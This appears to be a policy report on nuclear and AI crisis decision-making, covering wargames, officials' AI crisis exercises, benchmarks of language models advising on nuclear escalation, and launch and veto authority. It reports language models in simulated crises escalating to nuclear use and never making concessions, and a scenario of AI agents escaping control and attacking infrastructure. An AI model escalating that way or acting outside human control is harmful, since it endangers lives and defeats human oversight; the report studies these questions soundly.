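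| Reason for restraint | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

Players showed their most impressive restraint in a game called DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

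Other games may be weaker evidence of the players' caution. Ludvik complains that Pauly describes the first game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, hardly anyone would have considered a nuclear strike. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, the players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in such a limited conflict and that using them might cause escalation, but Pauly counted only the second reason.

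The reasons for restraint matter because they suggest when it might fail. A leader who holds back only because they fear retaliation may not hold back against a country that cannot retaliate. The small number of ethical arguments does not necessarily mean that ethical concerns were rare. An official who thinks a strike would be wrong may still tell colleagues that it would not work, because that argument is more likely to persuade them.

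Pauly also found that officials were much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This counts in leaders' favour, and it is a reason not to use students to predict what officials would do with nuclear weapons. Experience of war may also encourage caution. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of games at the American research institute RAND in the 1950s, many people there had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War, and few of them theorised about nuclear war lightly.

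Nobody dies in a wargame, so players may take risks they would refuse in office. They may also act more responsibly than they would under real pressure, because colleagues are watching. But during the Cuban missile crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had played in games designed by Thomas Schelling, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

Military planners' scenarios often include nuclear use, although no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. *Politically unthinkable* argues that these scenarios leave out the political difficulty of deciding to use one. Pauly's games included some of that difficulty, because officials had to justify a strike to one another.

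### Racing for advanced AI

The Paris game was a session of *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play the United States, China and two or more technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. The teams divide their researchers and computers among projects and choose two other actions, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's secrets. They can hide some of these choices. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety research.

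Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and included students, staff of AI companies and members of think tanks. At least 39 of the games had some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

If the companies made their research public, a race between them almost always developed. In a typical game, global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The commitment problem from bargaining theory can lead to such attacks.

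Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party then cheated. Governments tended to start negotiating too late. The best results came when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections, or when everyone paused before the most advanced stage. It also helped if each side promised to let the other keep its form of government. Even then, the players usually had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

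In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players took the danger seriously outside the game. Knowing the risk was evidently not enough to make them give up a lead. Perhaps they would have been more careful with real lives at stake, but a real president or chief executive would also have more to lose by waiting.

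The designers made some of these results more likely. They built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, made progress faster than they expected in reality, and gave teams separate conditions for winning. Three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the study. They wrote it partly from memory and had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so they give most frequencies in words such as "common" and "usually".

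Some findings depend on how players imagined other people. Teams playing China tended to take AI safety more seriously than teams playing companies, and at least as seriously as those playing the American government. This is weak evidence about the Chinese government, given where the players came from. Agreements also tended to collapse when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, but the facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

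### Officials in AI crises, 2025–26

RAND has run a larger series of exercises with current and former officials. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. In a typical exercise, ten to sixteen people spend two hours advising an imaginary American president. The crisis unfolds in two turns and usually gets worse in the second.

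*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, even if that meant skipping the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

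The players had the same briefing, so they differed largely because of their prior beliefs about a technology that nobody in the scenario fully understood. They wanted a government team that could quickly check the company's claim. A real president would need one too, because a company seeking public money has reason to exaggerate what it has built.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the series, describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario in the spring of 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts. In one run, all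 11 players were officials.

The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible:

- If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

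These plans conflict, because a president who sent ships towards Taiwan in the first week would find it much harder to get Chinese help in the second. The players found some measures that made sense in every case, such as protecting vital infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Finding such measures is a useful part of judgement, because they let a leader act before knowing who the enemy is. But the players doubted that the government could carry them out, and did not know which systems were most at risk or how to shut them down selectively.

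Other exercises involved more officials but less powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise in which 119 players, including senior officials, faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals using a government-backed AI model.

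None of these four scenarios includes a true superintelligence, and it would be hard to write one that did. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise about rapid AI development. He found this difficult because any plan a human player came up with was probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Such games can test how governments treat one another as AI advances, but they probably understate what the AI could do.

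### AI models as national leaders

If officials find these problems so hard, perhaps AI could supply some of the judgement they lack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the full results of the simulated nuclear crises mentioned in the first section, in which GPT-5.2 held back until it faced a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. The models played the leaders of two invented superpowers, who resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

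In each turn a model went through these steps:

1. It assessed the situation, the opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

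The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation or higher.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above an actual tactical strike. The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was, because both times an accident turned a smaller action into all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

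In more than 600 choices, no model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a small gesture to surrender. Kennedy gave up missiles in Turkey to end the Cuban crisis, but these models did not make even a symbolic offer when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules encouraged this behaviour. Whichever side escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, if its opponent did not launch one in the same turn. No real leader could expect to benefit from winning this way. The models may therefore have understood the game well, and their play is weak evidence of what they would recommend in a real crisis.

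The finding about deadlines also rests on few games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would have fallen in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the change.

Payne had no human players for comparison. Officials in Pauly's games were far more restrained than the models, but they played different scenarios under different rules. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared experts and models more directly, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. They found that the models of that time could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

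### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested models as advisers instead of players. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. Jensen and colleagues turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, each time recommending one of a few fixed options.

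In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but it seems far more willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's. Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counts whole games rather than single answers. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of turns, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, the average length. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the rules, deadlines and opponents. A model's behaviour in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

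The models often changed their advice when they saw the same escalation question again:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

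Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since a weak state can have more reason to rely on nuclear threats. The advice also reflected real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the same model could steer opposing leaders toward different choices.

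Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always support arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The fixed answer options may partly explain this. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers in a small sample of arms-control questions, the models did so 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions.

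### AI as an adviser to leaders

Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence which options a leader considers. That influence is easy to abuse if a model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time when asked about a particular crisis. An official who wants support for a threat could ask five times, with a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and show the leader only that answer. A careful staff would ask many times and report how often the model made each recommendation. This would reveal the variation but would not correct an error that the model makes every time.

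The models' reasoning was sometimes better than their choices. Before GPT-5.2's final strike in one of Payne's games, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but then predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat. A leader who saw only that prediction would have been misled, but one who read the full analysis could have used the warning even though Gemini did not. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a coming attack, which was the danger during Able Archer in 1983, and it de-escalated.

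Leaders could also practise by playing many simulated crises against AI. Payne suggests that models could run thousands of games, once researchers know where the models play like humans. The danger is that leaders would learn the rules of the simulation. Anyone who practised on Payne's game would learn that escalating works and making concessions doesn't, which would be a terrible lesson to take into a real crisis.

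Newer models have replaced all those tested in these two studies. The benchmark included later versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's games did, but neither study covers the models a leader would probably consult in December 2026. Those models may be steadier and better at predicting opponents, or they may have different faults.

Even a more capable model would need a different kind of test, because the benchmark has no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues also did not put its questions to human experts, who might themselves disagree with one another or change their minds. They recommend collecting experts' answers and studying how people and models make decisions together. For instance, researchers could have two groups of officials play the same crisis, one with an AI adviser and one without, and see which group notices more options, predicts the opponent more accurately and more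 often finds a settlement that both sides prefer to war.

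## Who can decide alone, and who can stop them

Only someone with the power to refuse an order or withhold consent can stop a leader who ignores advisers, human or artificial. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024).

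This arrangement began partly as a check on the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how General Groves drafted the order to bomb Japan in 1945, and how the secretary of war and the army chief approved it with little involvement from Truman. Truman took control of any further use that August, and in 1948 his National Security Council put the president's authority in writing. Kennedy later said that there was no logical reason for a president to have this power, and that presidents had it because of history.

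### From warning to launch

The American procedure dates from the Cold War, when planners feared a surprise Soviet attack. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half as long.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost immediate | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines |
| Alert | A few minutes | Military crews assess the warning, and officers connect the president with senior advisers |
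| Radar check | About 10 minutes after the missiles take off | Ground radars may confirm the attack |
| Decision | Less than 10 minutes | The president hears the options and picks one, or waits |
| Order | About 1 minute | A Pentagon command centre confirms the president's identity and sends a coded message |
| Launch | 2 minutes for land-based missiles, about 15 for submarines | Crews check the codes and fire |

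These stages can overlap, so the president may have to choose before the radars confirm anything. A military aide carries the options everywhere in a briefcase. After Carter complained that the plans were too dense, officials cut them down to a list that one former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also ask for a new plan, but in a crisis planners would have time to prepare only a small strike. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is adding options. Smaller options could spare a president the choice between a huge strike and nothing, but they could also make nuclear use more tempting.

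Refusals by a few missile crews would not stop a launch. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and if any two crews turn their keys, the missiles launch and nobody can recall them.

The president's hardest task may be deciding whether to believe a warning of nuclear attack. If a convincing false alarm happened once in twenty years and the chance of a real surprise attack were 0.1% a year, about 98% of convincing alarms would be false. In a crisis that raised the chance of attack to 10% a year, only a third would be false. A president has the most reason to doubt an alarm in quiet times. Even in a crisis, submarines at sea could still retaliate if the president waited.

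### What officers may refuse

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent a launch once the president has ordered it. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) disputes the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they like. The two accounts differ mainly over illegal orders, which officers must refuse. Under the laws of war, a strike must be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose.

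Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask why, and that he could not imagine them replying, "You got it, boss." The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to discussion and a revised order more often than to refusal.

Only the officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object. Missile crews underground would see valid codes but not the reasons for the order. The law also allows much more in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, thinks a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans could count as proportionate, for example. Officers who would refuse an absurd order in peacetime might therefore carry out a reckless one during a war, which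 Weaver considers the greater danger.

Senior officials have twice improvised extra safeguards. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told commanders to check with him or Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal authority to block a launch order.

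The people who carry out a US nuclear launch order face stricter screening than the president, who gives it. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), supervisors can suspend people from nuclear duties if medication or short-term stress might impair them. The programme covers the department's personnel and contractors, but not the president.

Presidents' reluctance has probably mattered more than any of these checks. Kos's *A Sobering Duty* found that most presidents were horrified by the plans for nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons, though they did not always take their advisers' advice.

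### The other nuclear states

Britain gives its leader similar power. The government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* confirms that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. According to a ministry answer in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Submarines*, legal advice contributes to the decision, and the submarine's commander must confirm that the order is authentic. Each prime minister also writes a "letter of last resort" telling submarine commanders what to do if London appears to have been destroyed, as the Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* explains. A new prime minister can therefore make their most important nuclear decision within days of taking office, though with time to think.

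Some other states involve more people, at least on paper.

| State | Who authorises nuclear use | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have command briefcases, but outsiders do not know whether either must agree |
| China | The Communist Party's top leaders | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the forces |
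| France | The president | The chief of the defence staff has the order carried out |
| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs | A second council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its decisions |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | Ministers and military chiefs sit on it, and the armed forces control the weapons |

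A committee is a weak check if the leader can remove its members. In January 2026 China announced investigations into two senior generals on the Central Military Commission, which left Xi with only one other active member. In Pakistan, by contrast, the prime minister may have less control than the table suggests, because a 2025 constitutional amendment created a commander of the nuclear forces whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation.

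Storing warheads apart from missiles can be a better safeguard than requiring a committee to approve a launch. India, Pakistan and China have traditionally stored many of their warheads this way, so carrying out a sudden order would take more people and more time. That protection shrinks as they put more weapons on submarines or on alert.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the dilemma that all these states face. A government wants to prevent any launch without its permission, but it also wants its forces to be able to launch whenever it decides to. Every extra lock or required signature helps prevent an unauthorised launch but may also hinder an authorised one.

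### Promises to keep humans in control

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, not that a machine would decide.

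Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the leadership, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Outsiders also have no way to inspect the software in another country's command centre.

Even a state that kept the promise could let a model assess the warning and rank the options, leaving the president two minutes to approve one.

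### Proposals for reform

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring congressional approval for any nuclear first strike. They argue that such a strike starts a war, and that the Constitution leaves that decision to Congress. Critics reply that the country could already be at war when a first strike is considered, and that the president has broad authority over the armed forces in wartime. They add that it may be unclear whether an enemy attack has begun.

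The Iran war gives another reason for doubt. Trump attacked without congressional approval (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*). In June both houses voted to withdraw American forces, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48, but the resolution lacked the force of law and the war continued (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). Markey and Lieu's bill would have more effect if it became law, because it would give officers a clear reason to treat an unapproved first strike as illegal. They would need to know only whether Congress had approved the strike, without having to judge whether it was proportionate.

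Congress might be too slow or too divided to decide, so other reformers would require a second person's consent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. The vice president, whom voters elect and the president cannot dismiss, would be more independent. Anyone whose consent was required might be dead or out of reach in a crisis, so the law would have to name substitutes.

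The main objection to all these schemes is that they could weaken deterrence. Participants in a discussion at CSIS, a Washington research institute, worried that limits on the president could delay a response to an imminent attack and make American threats less credible. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that in the vast majority of scenarios there would be time to involve several people. A rule that covered only first use would also leave the president free to retaliate immediately.

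Even a veto over retaliation might not tempt an enemy to attack. Using the earlier brinkmanship values of 100 for winning and −1,000 for nuclear war, attacking makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9%. A second official who might block one order in ten would lower that chance from 100% to 90%. The objection is stronger when it concerns allies. The United States has long hinted that it might use nuclear weapons first to defend them, and that threat is already hard to believe. If carrying it out also required a vote in Congress, some allies might decide to build their own bombs.

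A promise of no first use has the same drawback. China has made one without conditions, India has made one with exceptions for chemical and biological attacks, and the United States has always refused to make one. Such promises are easy to break and rivals often distrust them, but they can shape which weapons a country buys and how it trains its forces.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would instead give the president more time by taking land-based missiles off high alert and ending the option to launch them on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike. These are good reasons to leave the missiles switched on, but a president could still make it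 policy to wait until warheads landed and rely on submarines to retaliate.

Medical assessment deals with longer-lasting problems. The 25th Amendment lets the vice president take over if the vice president and a majority of the cabinet, or another body that Congress creates, declare the president unable to serve. Congress has never created that body. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026), a bill from Representative Jamie Raskin, would set up a 17-member commission, including at least eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists. If Congress asked for an examination, the commission would have 72 hours to do it and another 72 to report.

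This would be far too slow for a missile warning but could help with a president whose health was visibly declining. Requiring both parties to choose members makes abuse harder, though a president's opponents could still demand examinations for political reasons. Arab News reported in *US Democratic lawmaker Raskin seeks commission to oversee removal of presidents* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to advance in the Republican-controlled House. The bill will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

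Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, because every alternative has serious drawbacks. But sole authority has serious drawbacks too, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* notes that there has been little systematic analysis of the proposed alternatives. The case for requiring consent to first use is stronger than the case for limiting retaliation, because officers would usually have time to seek consent and a wrongly blocked strike would usually do less harm than a wrongly approved one.

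### Who can stop an AI project

Nobody has comparable sole authority over frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). A nuclear order is one person's decision and takes effect within minutes, whereas AI policy involves many decisions over months or years about chips, training, release and military use. Companies make most of these decisions first, and governments then permit, change or block them.

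| Body | Main powers over frontier AI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US president and agencies | Executive orders, export controls, government contracts, emergency economic powers | Need a basis in existing law |
| US Congress | Can require licences, ban projects or authorise a takeover | Slow, and the president can veto its bills |
| US courts | Can block unlawful government action or order a company to obey the law | Must wait for somebody to sue |
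| US states | Can regulate companies that operate there | Congress can override them |
| Chinese Communist Party leadership | Directs ministries, regulators and the courts | Depends on what officials and companies report |
| Chinese regulators | Can require security reviews and keep a service off the market | Rules for public services do not cover models kept inside a company |
| China's National People's Congress | Passes laws | Its full session has never voted down a bill |

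An American executive order tells agencies how to use powers they already have. One from 2 June 2026 lets the National Security Agency decide which AI models count as "covered" and sets up a voluntary review before their release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The order disclaims any power to require a licence. But the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government gained that power in practice ten days later, when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the public market.

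Export controls can apply to customers inside the United States because American law may treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Emergency economic powers also work best where there is a foreign connection, because they let a president who has declared an emergency block many dealings with foreigners. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, so in practice ending it may take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

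Seizing a company would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI laboratory would face the same obstacle, though the government can gain a good deal of control by offering or withholding contracts.

American courts can probably restrain a president more effectively on AI than on war. An AI company has the money and time to sue, and Anthropic is already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models. The states are a weaker check. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law lets a governor halt a model's training.

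China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. Xi heads the party, and party bodies give instructions to the ministries and regulators that supervise companies. A 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian property for national defence. No independent court could block a decision by the leadership to stop a project. But companies and local governments want to succeed in AI, so they may hide problems from the people who could act on them.

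Both countries have clearer procedures for controlling a model's release than for controlling its development. This would be a serious gap if a dangerous system could escape or seize resources before its release.

### When a veto helps

A veto preserves whatever would happen if nobody agreed to act. Adding a veto over a nuclear launch makes disaster less likely, because the alternative to launching is usually peace. But if AI development may continue by default, adding a veto over a halt could make disaster more likely.

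Suppose five bodies must all approve a halt to a dangerous project, and each has an independent 80% chance of approving it. The project would be halted only 33% of the time. If any one body could order the halt, the chance would be almost 100%, but safe projects would also be stopped more often. If each body had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe project, at least one would do so 23% of the time. Having several bodies would also add less protection if they had the same loyalties or relied on the same faulty briefing.

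One solution is to make it easy to halt an AI model briefly and harder to halt it for long. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict AI models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The president could then act quickly against a dangerous model, but would find it harder to use the power to punish a critic or favour a friend's company.

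Agreements with other countries involve a similar choice. Kennedy could trade away the missiles in Turkey because he did not need approval from Congress, where some leaders wanted to invade Cuba. A treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. But the next president can abandon such a deal without Congress too. A rival worried about America's future power has more reason to trust a promise if several bodies would have to agree to break it. For AI, a president could accept a halt of a few months on executive authority where the law allowed it, then ask the Senate to approve a treaty for a longer halt while inspectors checked that the other side had stopped.

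## What leaders now in office have done about AI

By autumn 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies were slowing their work, and governments had to decide whether to use their powers over it. Among leaders of nuclear-armed states, Trump, Xi and Burnham have said and done the most about AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his government now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, so an American official who mentions SI may mean any AI, not only AI that far exceeds the best humans.

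### American decisions from May to August

In May Trump called off an executive order on AI. On 2 June he signed one that set up a voluntary review of powerful models before their release, and he issued a security memorandum the same month. On 12 June his government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, which forced them off the public market. In August the administration drew up a framework for AI that it has not published.

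A president who thinks delay is the main danger would prefer a voluntary review to compulsory licences, and the June directive showed that the government could still act quickly against a particular model. But companies could not have predicted the directive. They had just learned that review was voluntary when one of them lost the use of two products under a different power. A company that expects such treatment has a reason to tell the government less. The framework is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge it, and companies cannot follow it unless officials have shown it to them privately.

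### Seven statements in ten weeks

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also scaled back his company's development and wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%.

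Trump answered these warnings many times over the following weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Trump's position |
|---|---|
| 13 September | "Negative forces" are predicting things that will not happen, but he is not against some guardrails |
| 14 September | The only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president |
| 22 September | The United States will encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it |
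| 24 September, before meeting Xi | He wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the Justice Department is the guardrail |
| 24 September, in the meeting, by China's account | AI concerns the future of humanity, and the two countries should cooperate on it |
| 9 November | The risks are manageable, and he is open to guardrails |
| 19 November | He opposes strong regulation but wants "at least minimum guardrails" |

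The first entry comes from Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026), and the three entries from 22 and 24 September come from Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The 9 November date is that of the Reuters article *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

Trump consistently wanted to beat China and opposed international control of AI, but his account of the danger changed. In September he also called fears about AI a hoax, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI concerns the future of humanity. China's foreign ministry may have polished his words, and the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

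Trump accepted some guardrails on 13 September, ruled them out on the 14th and accepted them again in November. The evidence about AI can hardly have changed overnight, so at least one of the two September statements did not reflect a considered estimate of the risk. He was dismissing the warnings in September, but by November he was offering to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. His supporters can argue that he changed course because he listened. Kennedy also changed his mind during the Cuban missile crisis, but he moved in one direction and gave his reasons.

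He may also have been speaking to different audiences, since a president can reassure investors in public while preparing for trouble in private. If he was, his decisions are better evidence of what he believes than his statements are.

Trump also makes a case for pressing ahead that does not depend on the word "hoax". He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports his view that AI will do "more good than bad". If an American pause would give China a lasting advantage, falling behind could be the larger danger. Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. But "more good than bad" describes AI's usual effects, and a technology that does far more good than harm nearly every day could still carry a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

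### The "smart president" claim

In his post of 14 September, Trump wrote that AI needs no control except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country has this "in spades" (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

Taken literally, the post conflicts with Trump's own policy. He had set up a review of new models in June, and ten days after the post he named the Justice Department as the guardrail. A more charitable reading is that a capable president can handle dangers as they appear, so Congress doesn't need to pass new laws. The government did use existing powers to take two models off the market in June. A law written in 2026 might also be out of date by 2028, and it would not bind China.

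Even so, a clever president needs information. Kennedy, for example, did not know about the tactical warheads in Cuba. A president today cannot act on a danger inside a company if nobody has reported it. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would take no power away from the president and would make a good one more effective. The argument for relying on a smart president may count against rigid limits on AI, but not against a reporting law.

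The president also has to believe there is something to look for. A president who is sure a warning is false has no reason to investigate it, whatever legal powers they hold. Intelligence doesn't prevent this kind of certainty, and the officials in Friedman's survey were often wrong when they felt completely sure.

AI will still need managing after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Suppose each president independently has a 90% chance of being good enough for the task. The chance that four in a row would all be good enough is only 66%. If a law caught half of the failures, the chance of getting safely through all four presidencies would rise to 81%. The law would not have to be better than a good president's judgement, because it would matter mainly under a bad president.

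A defender could answer that Congress might write a bad law that would hinder even good presidents. That objection is reasonable for a law that fixed technical limits for a decade, but weaker for one that required reports and outside tests, or that expired unless Congress renewed it.

### The Washington summit

Xi's state visit gave Trump a chance to deal with the rival he worried about. American and Chinese officials held talks the weekend before to prepare for it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for such incidents.

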